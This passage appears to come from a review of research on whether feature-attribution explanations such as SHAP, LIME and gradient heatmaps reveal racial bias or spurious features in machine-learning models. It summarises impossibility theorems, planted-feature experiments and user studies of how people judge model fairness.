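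A classifier that predicts race directly from the inputs could rely on inputs that the model doesn't use. The inspector can't use these inputs because their marginal Shapley values are always zero. High accuracy from the inspector shows that race can be recovered from the explanations, but the proxy may still have little effect on anyone's score. In a linear model, an input's marginal Shapley value is its weight times its distance from the average. A tiny weight makes these values small, but the inspector may be able to predict race from small values just as well as from large ones.

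Popoola and Sheppard's (2026) survey, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, goes further and argues that explanations computed after training can never certify that a model's reasoning is fair. The arrests example somewhat supports this view, because the attributions could be the same whether arrests measure offending fairly or reflect biased policing.

### When a score of zero means nothing

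A nonzero marginal score proves that a model relies on race somewhere, but a score of zero doesn't prove that it ignores race. Suppose a model uses race and age, each of the four groups has the same number of defendants, and the predicted risks are as follows.

| | R = 1 | R = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 60% | 40% |
| 25 or over | 20% | 80% |

For a young defendant with R = 1, revealing race first lowers the expected risk from 50% to 40%, while revealing it after age raises the risk from 50% to 60%. The two effects cancel, so race gets a Shapley value of zero, yet changing this person's race would lower their predicted risk by 20 points. Race and age are independent here, so the marginal and conditional versions agree. An auditor who also looked at older defendants would find race scores of 0.2 and −0.2 and realise that something was wrong, but the young defendant would not realise this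 from a single explanation.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a much more general result about inputs that vary continuously, such as age or income. It covers methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline data. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

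The theorem concerns someone who wants to know how a model responds to small changes in one input. They pick two possibilities, for example that the output doesn't change at all or that it rises steeply, and use the attribution to decide between them. Whatever rule they follow,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Sensitivity and specificity are the rule's chances of being right under each of the two possibilities, each measured on the model where the rule does worst. For a coin toss they add up to 1, and no rule based on the attribution is guaranteed to do better.

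To see why, suppose age is the only input to a risk model. Completeness then requires age's score to equal a person's predicted risk minus the average prediction. One model might predict 60% for everyone between 20 and 30, with an average of 40% over all ages. A 25-year-old gets an age score of 0.2, although being a year older would make no difference. In another model, risk might fall steeply between 20 and 30 and equal the average at 25. A 25-year-old then gets an age score of zero, although being a year older would lower the predicted risk substantially. The score depends on the model's predictions at distant ages, which are irrelevant to the effect of small changes around 25.

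The theorem requires baseline data that include values beyond the small range of interest. It also requires a type of model flexible enough to combine any behaviour within that range with almost any straight-line pieces outside it, as neural networks of reasonable size can. The theorem doesn't cover a race column with two values, because such a column can't change by a small amount, but the example with race and age shows that Shapley values can still mislead for such a column.

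The theorem covers the worst case, so attributions may or may not work for typical models. Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that they do. They prove that for a family of simple curves with randomly chosen coefficients, the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time. They also trained neural networks on eight standard data sets and varied one numerical input at a time by up to 10% of its range. In almost every case, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing at which inputs mattered. Simple gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did well on images.

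People use SHAP to find out what would happen if an input changed, so these tests are relevant even though they involve small changes and SHAP explains how a case differs from the average. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an entry requirement had no effect on how well the treatment appeared to work.

The theorem doesn't rule out every kind of explanation. For linear models, most attribution methods are correct. Plain gradients, which aren't complete, reliably show the effect of sufficiently small changes. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar distinction between simple and complex models of other types. In the paper's terms, an explanation is informative if it narrows down how the model could behave on other cases, beyond what the prediction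 already shows. SHAP is uninformative when the model could be a decision tree of any size, but informative if the user knows that the tree has only a few levels of questions. Seeing a limited number of explanations instead of one doesn't remove the problem. A person who challenges a prediction may therefore need some assurance that the model is simple before they can learn anything reliable from the explanation.

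The theorem also doesn't rule out testing a model by running it repeatedly on changed inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to check whether 10 pixels of a watermark affect a model whose output can't change too abruptly. The check would never report an effect that doesn't exist, and it would detect a real one more than 90% of the time. If race is a column with two values, checking whether it affects the prediction for one defendant takes one extra run with the other value.

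## Do attributions find a spurious feature nobody suspected?

Someone who suspects that a model uses a defendant's race can easily test this by changing the race and running the model again. But this doesn't help with a feature that nobody has thought of, such as a metal token in the corner of an X-ray. Attribution methods seemed able to find such features because they score every part of the input.

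Ribeiro and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration when they introduced LIME in 2016. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, to see whether people would notice that it was bad. They picked its 20 training photographs so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 new photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

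Twenty-seven graduate students who had all taken a machine learning course saw ten of the wolf-husky classifier's answers. Eight answers were right, and the two errors were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. After they saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

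This was a small and fairly easy test. About half of the photographs had snow, both errors suggested that the model was using it, and almost half of the students had thought of it without help. The test had no comparison group, so some students may have noticed the snow only because they looked at the photographs a second time.

The team also tested people with no training in machine learning, using the classifier of Christian and atheist posts that relied on words like "Posting". That classifier was 94.0% accurate on held-out posts but only 57.3% accurate on religious and atheist websites. A second version, trained after the team removed many of the misleading words, scored 88.6% on the posts and 69.0% on the websites. Crowd workers who compared explanations from both were good at picking the second, although the first scored higher on held-out posts, the usual test of accuracy. Other workers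 improved the first classifier by marking words to delete, each spending less than four minutes per round.

Researchers soon found spurious features that nobody had planted. About a fifth of the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC, a standard image collection, have a watermark in the lower left corner, and attributions revealed that a classifier used it to recognise horses. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) applied a detector of unusual images to the same collection, and some of the detector's attribution heatmaps also highlighted the watermarks more than the horses.

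Such models are known as "Clever Hans" predictors, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic around 1900 but took its answers from the questioner's reactions. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) predicted that explanations would become a routine part of checking models for this problem. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) shows with attribution methods that the problem is widespread in models that learn without labels, and many other systems build on these models.

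Attributions can lead to real discoveries, but we can't tell from published successes how often they miss a spurious feature, because researchers can't report a feature they never noticed. To measure how often this happens, researchers have to plant a spurious feature themselves.

### A hidden tag, stripes and blur

Adebayo and colleagues imagine an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag. To find out whether explanations would help her, they trained neural networks on three tasks: judging a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and recognising ten breeds of dog. They added a spurious feature (a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class only. Among the hand X-rays, for example, only those in the pre-puberty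 class had the tag.

They then checked that each model relied on the feature by adding it to images the model had put in a class other than the one associated with the feature. The spurious score is the share of these images that the model then put in the associated class. They called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three features.

To compare heatmaps, they used a standard measure of visual similarity. Identical images score 1, and the team treated 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity and 0.2 to 0.4 as weak. They made three comparisons:

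- **Known feature:** the spurious model's heatmap for an image with the feature, against an ideal heatmap that marks only the feature. A high score is good.
- **Unknown feature:** the spurious model's heatmap against a normal model's, for an image without the feature. A high score is bad, because the spurious model then looks normal.
- **False alarm:** a normal model's heatmap against the spurious model's, for an image with the feature. A high score is bad, because the normal model then looks spurious. A variant compares the normal model's heatmap with the ideal one.

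The four methods tested were plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and Guided Backpropagation. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many slightly noisy copies of the image, and Guided Backpropagation discards negative signals as it traces the calculation backwards. The table shows the average scores for hand X-rays and the tag.

| Comparison | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
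|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known feature | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Unknown feature | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm, against the ideal heatmap | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The first row shows that the heatmap mostly marks the tag when the tag is in the image and the model relies on it. Blur was much harder to detect. The known-feature scores for hand X-rays were between 0.13 and 0.21, so even an engineer who suspected the background would have had trouble confirming it.

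But the last row shows that the heatmaps also marked the tag, only a little less strongly, when the model ignored it. For dog breeds, plain gradients matched the ideal heatmap slightly better for the normal model (0.76) than for the spurious one (0.71). An engineer who suspected a tag and saw the heatmap mark it would have learned very little. Guided Backpropagation had the best scores for known features and the worst for false alarms. This fits earlier findings, which the team cites, that such methods barely depend on the later layers of a network, where it forms its answer.

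The second row is harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps do not reveal the tag when nobody knows about it. For Guided Backpropagation this follows easily, since the two models' heatmaps look much the same. The other three methods score between 0.35 and 0.39, only weak similarity on the team's own scale, so their heatmaps did differ. But the engineer has just one model and no normal one to compare it with, so a slightly unusual heatmap of a child's hand wouldn't make her think of hospital tags.

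The team found much the same problem with two other kinds of explanation. Concept activation measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when the team tested for them, with fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. But when the team tested only medically relevant concepts, such as the wrist, the results gave no sign that the model relied on a spurious feature. The other method ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. It helps only if the user starts from an image that has the spurious feature and notices that the top-ranked images have it too.

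A program could suggest concepts by cutting images into pieces. When the team tried this, the program isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples, and it didn't work for stripes or blur.

### What 200 people made of the explanations

Similarity scores can't show what a person would notice, so the team also ran a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned only one of two groups about possible spurious features. The table gives the median ratings.

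| Explanation | Normal model, not warned | Normal model, warned | Spurious model, not warned | Spurious model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Participants who were not warned did not clearly reject the spurious model, whichever explanation they saw. Among those who were warned, only the participants who saw concept scores gave the model a median rating below the midpoint. Concept scores had an advantage because they can include a bar for the spurious feature itself, while people looking at a heatmap have to work out what the bright area means.

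Without a warning, explanations lowered the spurious model's median rating from 4 to 3, whichever of the three types people saw, and the team reports these differences as statistically significant. But the normal model also had a median of 3 with influential images, so these may have made people more cautious in general. SmoothGrad had the most promising results for finding unsuspected features, because people rated the normal model one point higher than the spurious one with or without a warning. Still, a noncommittal rating of 3 would not stop a hospital from using the model or tell a developer what to fix.

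### A feature that isn't in the picture

Even an accurate attribution, read carefully, can miss a spurious feature if the input being explained doesn't contain it. Suppose a model adds up evidence from the bones in an X-ray and then adds a large bonus if there is a tag in the corner. For an X-ray without a tag, the bonus is zero, so the whole output comes from the bones, and an accurate attribution gives them all the credit. A model that used the bones in the same way but ignored tags would get exactly the same heatmap, because the two models differ only on X-rays with tags.

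The formulas for particular methods lead to the same result. Integrated Gradients gives a score of zero to any pixel that matches the baseline. If the baseline is a black image and the corner of the X-ray is black, the corner scores zero, even if the model relies only on tags. LIME removes words but never adds them, so "Chicago" can't get a score in a review that doesn't mention it.

Tables of data are different, because everyone has a value in every column. Suppose a column records whether each patient has a tag, 20% of patients have one, and a tag adds 10 points to the model's output. A patient without a tag then has a marginal Shapley value of 10 × (0 − 0.2) = −2 for that column, which reveals that the model relies on the tag. Likewise, a defendant of any race has a value in the race column. But this works only if someone has made a column for the feature, which is unlikely for a feature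 that nobody suspects.

With photographs and text, a user therefore has to come across a case that contains the feature. If a share q of the cases contain it and someone looks at n of them at random, the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

For the horse watermarks, q is about 0.2, so anyone who looked at ten horse pictures had an 89% chance of seeing a watermark. If only 1% of the pictures had one, the chance would be 10%, and raising it to 90% would take about 230 pictures. The engineer's chance could also be zero, if her hospital doesn't use tags and she tests the model only on X-rays taken there.

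One remedy is to look at the training data instead. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) planted a small patch in some of a network's training images, then examined a picture of a sheep that the network had misclassified. The picture didn't contain the patch, so an ordinary heatmap of it couldn't reveal the problem. The paper's method finds the training images that led to the error and highlights the pixels in them that mattered, which here included the patch. When more of the training images contained the patch, the network relied on it more and the method gave it higher scores. Someone still has to recognise the highlighted patch as a problem.

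### Information that people can't see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that Adebayo and colleagues had used poor measures. In a demonstration with simple shapes, Cardozo's team replaced the heatmaps with noise, which can't reveal anything about a model. The noise scored 0.965 on the measure for known features and 0.996 on the other two, nearly the same as an ideal set of heatmaps. Adebayo and colleagues had estimated a similarity close to zero for two images of random noise, so the scores seem to depend heavily on the images and how researchers prepare them. Without a baseline for each case, it is hard to tell what a score of 0.4 or 0.8 means.

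Their alternative replaces the human user with a second model. For each planted feature, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They used heatmaps from 70 networks of each kind to train a classifier to judge, from a single heatmap, whether the network relied on the feature. They tested the classifier on the remaining 60 networks, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table shows its accuracy with Integrated Gradients heatmaps. The "unrelated images" did not contain the feature and came from classes not linked to it.

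| Planted feature | Flat shapes, all images | Flat shapes, unrelated images | 3D shapes, all images | 3D shapes, unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square in the corner | 79.9% | 59.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Stripe | 83.1% | 68.9% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Noise over the whole image | 71.7% | 61.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |

Surprisingly, the classifier almost never made a mistake in the columns for unrelated images, even though the team could see nothing in the heatmaps of 3D shapes that would reveal a spurious network.

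Learning to rely on a stripe probably changes a network in many small ways, some of which affect how it processes images without stripes. The team had trained the classifier on enough networks that did and didn't rely on the stripe for it to recognise these side effects, so its success doesn't mean that the heatmaps showed the missing feature. It could identify a spurious network only because its training examples included others that relied on the same feature.

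That makes the classifier hard to use on a feature nobody suspects. To build one for the knee X-rays, the engineer would need dozens of networks that rely on hospital tags, and she couldn't make them without knowing about the tags. Cardozo and colleagues trained a new classifier for each feature, so their results don't show whether one could recognise reliance on a feature it wasn't trained on. They present the scores mainly as a way to compare explanation methods and as a reason to look for better ways to extract what the heatmaps contain. The two teams agree more than their titles suggest, since both found that people can't spot the problem by looking at the heatmaps.

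### Planted words

Highlighted words in a text are readable, but attribution methods often disagree about which words to highlight. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows an example from a film review. For the same model, one method gives the word "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, two others give it the lowest, and a fourth gives it a middling one. A developer who wondered whether the model relied on actors' names could find support for either answer.

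To test which methods to trust, they planted made-up words in film reviews and online comments. In the simplest case, a single word determined the label. In the second, a word affected the label only if another word was also present, and in the third, the order of two words determined the label. Models trained on these data scored almost 100% on test texts that could be classified correctly only by using the planted words, while models trained on the original data scored 50%. They could therefore be confident that the planted words were the most important ones. The table shows how often the planted words came top of the ranking for short film reviews, in BERT and in an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text in sequence.

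| Method | BERT, single word | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single word | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 99% | 100% | 95% | 51% |
| Gradient times input | 29% | 31% | 100% | 92% |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 29% | 31% | 100% | 83% |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 98% | 77% | 100% | 85% |

No method is best in every case. The size of the gradient is nearly perfect for BERT, but for the LSTM it tends to find one word of a pair and miss the other. In one test on online comments, a reader would have had to check the 26 highest-scoring words, on average, to find both. Gradient times input works well for the LSTM but fails for BERT.

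Small technical choices also change the results. Networks represent each word as a long list of numbers, so a gradient method must combine them into one score. For single words in BERT, using their overall size gave 99%, while averaging them, which lets positive and negative values cancel out, gave about 42%. For Integrated Gradients, replacing the baseline of zeros with BERT's symbol for a hidden word raised the figure from 29% to 71%.

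A developer who knows the model and the type of feature can use results like these to choose a method, but someone looking for an unsuspected feature doesn't know its type. The test also made the planted words easy to recognize as spurious, because they were strange symbols that appear nowhere in normal English. Anyone who saw one ranked at the top would know something was wrong, whereas the problem is much less obvious when the top-ranked word in a hotel review is "Chicago".

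A strange word at the top of the ranking can also be a false alarm. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained BERT and a newer version, ModernBERT, on sequences of 20 words or punctuation marks with random labels. The models had nothing to learn and did no better than chance. The top score should therefore have fallen equally often on each position and each symbol, but all six attribution methods were biased. Plain gradients usually had the strongest bias towards certain positions. With ModernBERT and sequences of full stops and commas, they were strongly biased towards the start of the text.

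Some of this bias may come from the models, since a network that has learned nothing useful can still respond more to some positions than to others. But the bias differed between methods applied to the same models, so part of it must come from the methods. With ModernBERT, the bias toward certain positions tended to be weaker and the bias toward particular symbols stronger, so upgrading the model didn't solve the problem.

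Kamp and colleagues also tested BERT on real sentences about causes and effects. They gave it three at a time, in every possible order, and the top-scoring word came from the last sentence slightly more often than it should have. They suggest treating disagreement between methods as a warning sign. In the artificial data, the method whose results on position differed most from the others was always the most biased. Two standard tests of faithfulness did not identify that method.

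### When the auditor knows which words to check

Attributions do better when someone has already listed the suspicious words. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) studied models that detect hate speech in online comments mentioning race, gender or religion. They swapped the words for one group with those for another, such as "black" for "white", and measured how much the model's confidence in its answer changed. They then checked whether this change was larger when the identity words in a comment had high attribution scores.

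The table shows six of the 16 variants of attribution methods tested, for comments about race and two models, BERT and the more recent language model Qwen3-4B. Occlusion hides one word at a time and records how the output changes. Attention scores come from weights that the network computes as it processes the text, and KernelSHAP approximates Shapley values. A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores track the effect of the swap perfectly. The last column comes from a small study in which people rated the bias.

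| Method | BERT | Qwen3-4B | People's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, ignoring the sign | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Gradient times input, overall size | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Gradient times input, average | 0.30 | 0.17 | −0.08 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.25 |

For BERT, the best scores are a useful guide to which predictions depend on race. Occlusion probably does well because hiding a word is similar to swapping it. The correlations for Qwen3-4B look weak, but the scores could still help find its biased predictions. Wang and colleagues ranked 4,000 predictions by the size of the gradient on the identity words. In the top half, swapping the group changed the model's confidence by an average of 5.02 percentage points, compared with 0.09 in the bottom half. Asking a much larger language model to pick out the biased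 predictions worked less well. The 399 it flagged had an average change of 4.42 points, but the rest averaged 2.35.

The list of suspicious words doesn't have to be complete. For gender, attributions detected bias almost as well when only a few pronouns were checked instead of 222 words for each gender. A method's results on standard faithfulness tests were a poor guide to how well it detected bias.

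The attributions also failed at a different task, choosing the fairest of several versions of a model. The team compared seven versions of each older model, such as BERT, and four of each newer one, such as Qwen3-4B. Most versions included some attempt to reduce bias. The team ranked the versions by their average attribution score on identity words. No attribution method consistently ranked them as well as swapping the groups in a few hundred sample comments, which often takes less computation too. For the newer models, the swaps put the versions in exactly the right order.

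Wang and colleagues suggest that attempts to reduce a model's bias also change how its attributions behave, so a score of 0.2 may not mean the same thing in two versions of the model. Earlier research they cite has shown that an owner can also deliberately build a model whose attributions hide its use of race.

In the user study, six participants read 48 comments about race with highlighted words and rated from 1 to 5 how much each prediction seemed to rely on racial bias. Their ratings matched the effect of the swap best when the highlights came from unsigned occlusion or from attention. Four of the six said unsigned highlights were more helpful because they were less noisy.

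The participants were poor judges of which highlights would help them. They rated the overall size of gradient times input the easiest to interpret, at 3.2 out of 5, but their bias ratings with it had a correlation of only 0.12 with the effect of the swap. They rated attention the hardest to interpret, at 2.3, but it had one of the highest correlations. Nobody rated the comments without highlights, so the study can't show how much the highlights helped. Participants were also told in the question to look for race.

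## Do people who see an explanation notice that a model is biased?

An attribution can show that a model counted race against a defendant, but readers have to judge for themselves that race should not count. Chen and colleagues argue more generally that an explanation can expose a model's mistakes only when the reader combines it with something they already know.

One paper distinguishes three things a person might understand about a case: the true answer, the model's answer, and whether the model is wrong. It reviews 32 studies of explanations and finds that every numerical measure of understanding in them assessed one or more of these. The paper then presents two theorems about what an explanation can add.

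1. If people can't see the model's prediction, an explanation computed from the model can help them work out what it is.
2. If people can see the prediction, such an explanation can't help them any further to find the true answer or recognise an error, unless they have some knowledge of the task.

So in a discovery task, a person and a model together can't do better than the model alone if the person lacks such knowledge.

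The second theorem assumes that the explanation is calculated only from the model and the case, without using the true answer, as with LIME, SHAP and gradients. It also assumes that the prediction is the best one the model can make and that the reader draws every conclusion the information allows. Under these conditions, the explanation adds no new information about the true answer, so a reader who knows nothing else can do no better than follow the prediction.

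Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an alien who doesn't understand human language and has to sort articles by topic. The model labels an article "sports" and highlights the word "basketball". The alien learns that the model connects this string of characters with the label, which may help it guess the model's answers for other articles. But it doesn't know what basketball is, so the highlight gives it no reason to trust or doubt the label. A human reader, who knows that basketball is a sport, would find the highlight reassuring and would be suspicious if the model had highlighted "the" instead.

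Even a confidence figure helps the alien only if it knows that the model's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. It could then reasonably doubt a label given with 51% confidence more than one given with 99%. People can find out whether confidence is a good guide only by comparing past predictions with true answers. Chen and colleagues recommend adding this kind of information to explanations. For example, a display could highlight "Chicago" and show that the model is right 90% of the time when that word is important.

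The theorems also assume an ideal reader. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) points out that a perfectly rational person with access to all the inputs wouldn't gain anything from the prediction either. Real people do benefit from predictions, and an explanation might help them make better use of facts they already have, though it still wouldn't help the alien, who doesn't know what the facts mean.

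### Noticing race is easier than finding an error

An accurate explanation can give readers all they need to notice that a model uses race. Even someone with no background knowledge could see that the feature labelled "race" has a long bar in a chart of feature importance. To object, readers also need a principle, such as that people with the same record should get the same rating. They don't need to know who reoffends for either step.

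To conclude that the prediction is wrong, a person must also believe that predictions based on race are wrong more often than others. Chen and colleagues assume that people can have useful beliefs of this kind, and divide them into beliefs about relevance (whether an input should count at all) and beliefs about mechanism (how it should count). An example of a belief about mechanism is that more education should lower the predicted risk of reoffending.

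Chen and colleagues acknowledge that both types can mislead. Race can help predict arrests, so a reader who overrules a model for using race could make the decisions fairer but the predictions less accurate.

An explanation can also teach people something new. For example, a few of the students in the fake-review experiments worked out the idea behind the highlighted words.

### An experiment with the labels removed

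Chen and colleagues then tested how people's beliefs affect their use of explanations. They asked 242 American adults to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant saw eight profiles, each with a person's age and education, a model's prediction, and a note on which of the two facts had influenced the prediction. There was no real model, so the researchers could pair any prediction with any explanation.

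For 106 of the participants, the researchers replaced "education" and "age" with "feature A" and "feature B", which put them in much the same position as the alien. The other 136 saw the real names. Before starting, they answered questions about their beliefs, and 70 thought that income rises with both age and education and that education matters more. The profiles were either young people with master's degrees or people in their late forties who had only been to middle school, so these 70 would expect the first group to earn more. The table shows how often they agreed with the model.

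| Model's prediction | Fact highlighted | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| As expected | Education | 90.7% |
| As expected | Age | 83.6% |
| Opposite | Age | 25.0% |
| Opposite | Education | 22.1% |

The explanation affected people's agreement with the model much less than the prediction did, so they seem to have judged the model mainly by whether they liked its answer. When the prediction matched what people already believed, an odd explanation (such as that a 24-year-old earns a lot because of her age) reduced agreement by 7 points, a statistically significant drop. When the prediction contradicted their beliefs, a sensible explanation raised agreement by only 3 points, and Chen and colleagues report no test of that difference.

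The result for participants who saw only "feature A" and "feature B" is less clear. According to the main text, they agreed with the model 70.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for those who saw the real names. This would support the idea that people without relevant beliefs follow the model. But an appendix gives agreement rates for the same group that average about 45%, which would mean that removing the names made people less likely to follow the model. Chen and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. They also say the experiment doesn't directly validate the theorems. It measured only agreement, and every participant saw explanations, so it couldn't show whether explanations help people find errors.

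### Readers who accept race as an input

People can learn that a model uses race and see nothing wrong with it. Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, tested this with 160 American crowd workers and a model trained on the Broward County data. Unlike COMPAS, their model took race as an input, along with age, the seriousness of the charge, prior convictions and juvenile convictions. It was right 67.1% of the time. Half of the workers saw this model, and the other half saw a version trained on data the researchers had altered to reduce racial bias. The alteration lowered the weight on being African American from 0.177 to −0.036.

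Each worker judged six defendants. For each one, the worker made a guess, saw the model's prediction with an explanation, and rated from 1 to 7 how fairly the software made the prediction. Each worker saw only one of four kinds of explanation. The table shows how each kind would look for Iliana, a young African American defendant who the model predicted would reoffend.

| Type of explanation | What it says |
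|---|---|
| Influence | Being African American counts as one plus sign towards reoffending, and being 18 to 29 counts as four |
| Demographic | 55% of African Americans in the training data reoffended, compared with 40% of white people |
| Sensitivity | If Iliana had been white, the model would have predicted that she would not reoffend |
| Case-based | Six of the ten people in the training data with identical details reoffended |

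For two of the six defendants, changing their race would have changed the prediction. Workers rated these two predictions as less fair than the other four, and they rated the original model as less fair than the altered one. The difference in ratings between the two groups of defendants was larger for workers who saw sensitivity or case-based explanations, which concern the individual case, than for those who saw influence or demographic explanations, which describe the whole model or its data.

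A low rating doesn't prove that a worker noticed the effect of race. Race had a small weight in this model, so it could change the prediction only in close cases, where the model's average confidence was 52%. A case-based explanation shows that a case is close but doesn't mention the effect of race. For example, it might show that just over half of the people with identical details reoffended. Several workers complained that such figures were too weak to justify the prediction, and workers could have given it a low rating for that reason alone.

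The close cases also show why noticing race doesn't help people correct the model's errors. If the model's confidence was accurate, its predictions in these cases were right about 52% of the time, and reversing them all would be right about 48% of the time. So although the worker has good reason to call such a prediction unfair, they don't have a better one to replace it with.

The sensitivity explanation is the most direct, since it states that a different race would have changed the result. It lowered fairness ratings only among workers who thought using race was unfair. The other 33.1%, who considered race a fair or neutral input, also didn't rate the original model as less fair than the altered one. Dodge and colleagues call these views "prior positions", but they asked about them after the six cases, so the explanations may have influenced the answers.

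Workers' general attitudes to technology also affected how fair they found the model. Those who trusted machine learning found it fairer when they saw an influence explanation, even though the explanation listed race among the inputs. Every group saw some kind of explanation, so the study can compare the four kinds but can't show whether any is better than none.

### Clearer displays and lower trust

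The design of a display also affects whether people think a model is biased. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) surveyed 818 people. Most knew little or nothing about machine learning, though 22 called themselves experts. Participants saw a model that used people's age, sex, education, occupation and working hours to recommend whether to give them loans. It approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women in a test set.

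Everyone saw the same seven scenarios, one of which compared a man and a woman who differed only in sex and got different answers. In the first part of the study, 438 people each saw one of six displays from five popular tools. Besides LIME and two SHAP charts, these included:

- **ELI5:** a coloured table of each input's contribution
- **Ceteris-Paribus profiles:** graphs of how the output changes as one input changes
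- **Anchors:** rules that usually guarantee the same prediction

All the displays used the same contribution scores and input order, so that the differences would come mainly from the design. The table shows average scores for how well people understood the model, how biased they thought it was and how much they trusted it.

| Display | Understanding | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
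| SHAP waterfall chart | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force plot | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-Paribus profiles | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

The two displays that people understood least made the model seem least biased and earned the most trust. Individuals who understood their display better also tended to report less trust (correlation −0.28). Perceived bias seems to explain this link. Each extra point of understanding went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias with 2.35 fewer points of trust. After the team controlled for perceived bias, understanding had no significant effect on trust.

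Three experiments with another 380 people tested whether these links were causal. Kaufman and colleagues report the effects as differences between averages, in standard deviations.

| Change | Understanding | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding exact values to the Ceteris-Paribus graphs | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replacing the biased model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
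| Making the display of the biased model more complicated | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

In the second experiment, the fairer model's approval rates were similar for men and women, and for older and younger people. Participants saw it as less biased, but the effect was modest. If the scores followed a bell curve, a random person who saw the biased model would report more bias than a random person who saw the fairer one about 59% of the time.

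The third experiment is more worrying because it implies that a company could make a biased model look better without hiding or falsifying anything. It used two displays of the same biased model, one as simple as possible and one that showed extra graphs when people moved the mouse over an input. People understood the two displays almost equally well, but the complicated one lowered perceived bias almost as much as making the model fairer had.

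However, the measure of perceived bias also captured complaints unrelated to discrimination. It combined four questions, including whether the model was fair, whether it included potentially discriminating factors and whether it used every input it should. Someone who wanted the model to consider applicants' savings would therefore score higher without noticing any discrimination. Some participants called even the fairer model discriminatory simply because the display listed sex and age, and all 19 non-binary participants called both models discriminatory. Someone who objects to any model that lists sex will correctly identify biased models but will also call fair ones discriminatory.

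Personal interest may have mattered more than design. People who thought the model would give them a loan, or would rightly refuse them one, reported 1.26 standard deviations more trust in it and 0.98 standard deviations less perceived bias. This is only a correlation, and people who trust a model may also expect it to treat them well. But an explanation that exposes bias could have little effect on readers who expect to benefit.

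### Women's colleges as a proxy for gender

In all of these studies, the protected attribute was among the inputs. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a model uses a proxy instead. They also measured people's decisions, which moved in a different direction from their opinions.

The 350 participants predicted whether people would repay small loans on time. The researchers used real records from the lending website Prosper, but made up each applicant's gender so that 60% of the men and 40% of the women had repaid on time. They also assigned each applicant a university, which for some of the women was a women's college. One model used gender, and another used the university instead, so it could penalise women through their colleges. Participants saw either the applicant's gender or university,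 along with five other inputs such as loan size and occupation.

Each participant judged ten loan applicants, five men and five women. The model always predicted that three of the men and two of the women would repay on time, so its demographic parity ratio was 40%/60%, or 0.67. Some participants also saw a bar chart of how much each input had contributed to the prediction. Participants were not told about fairness in this first half of the study, much as some participants in Adebayo and colleagues' study were not warned about spurious features. Afterwards, they rated the model's fairness on a five-point scale and explained why they had disagreed with its predictions.

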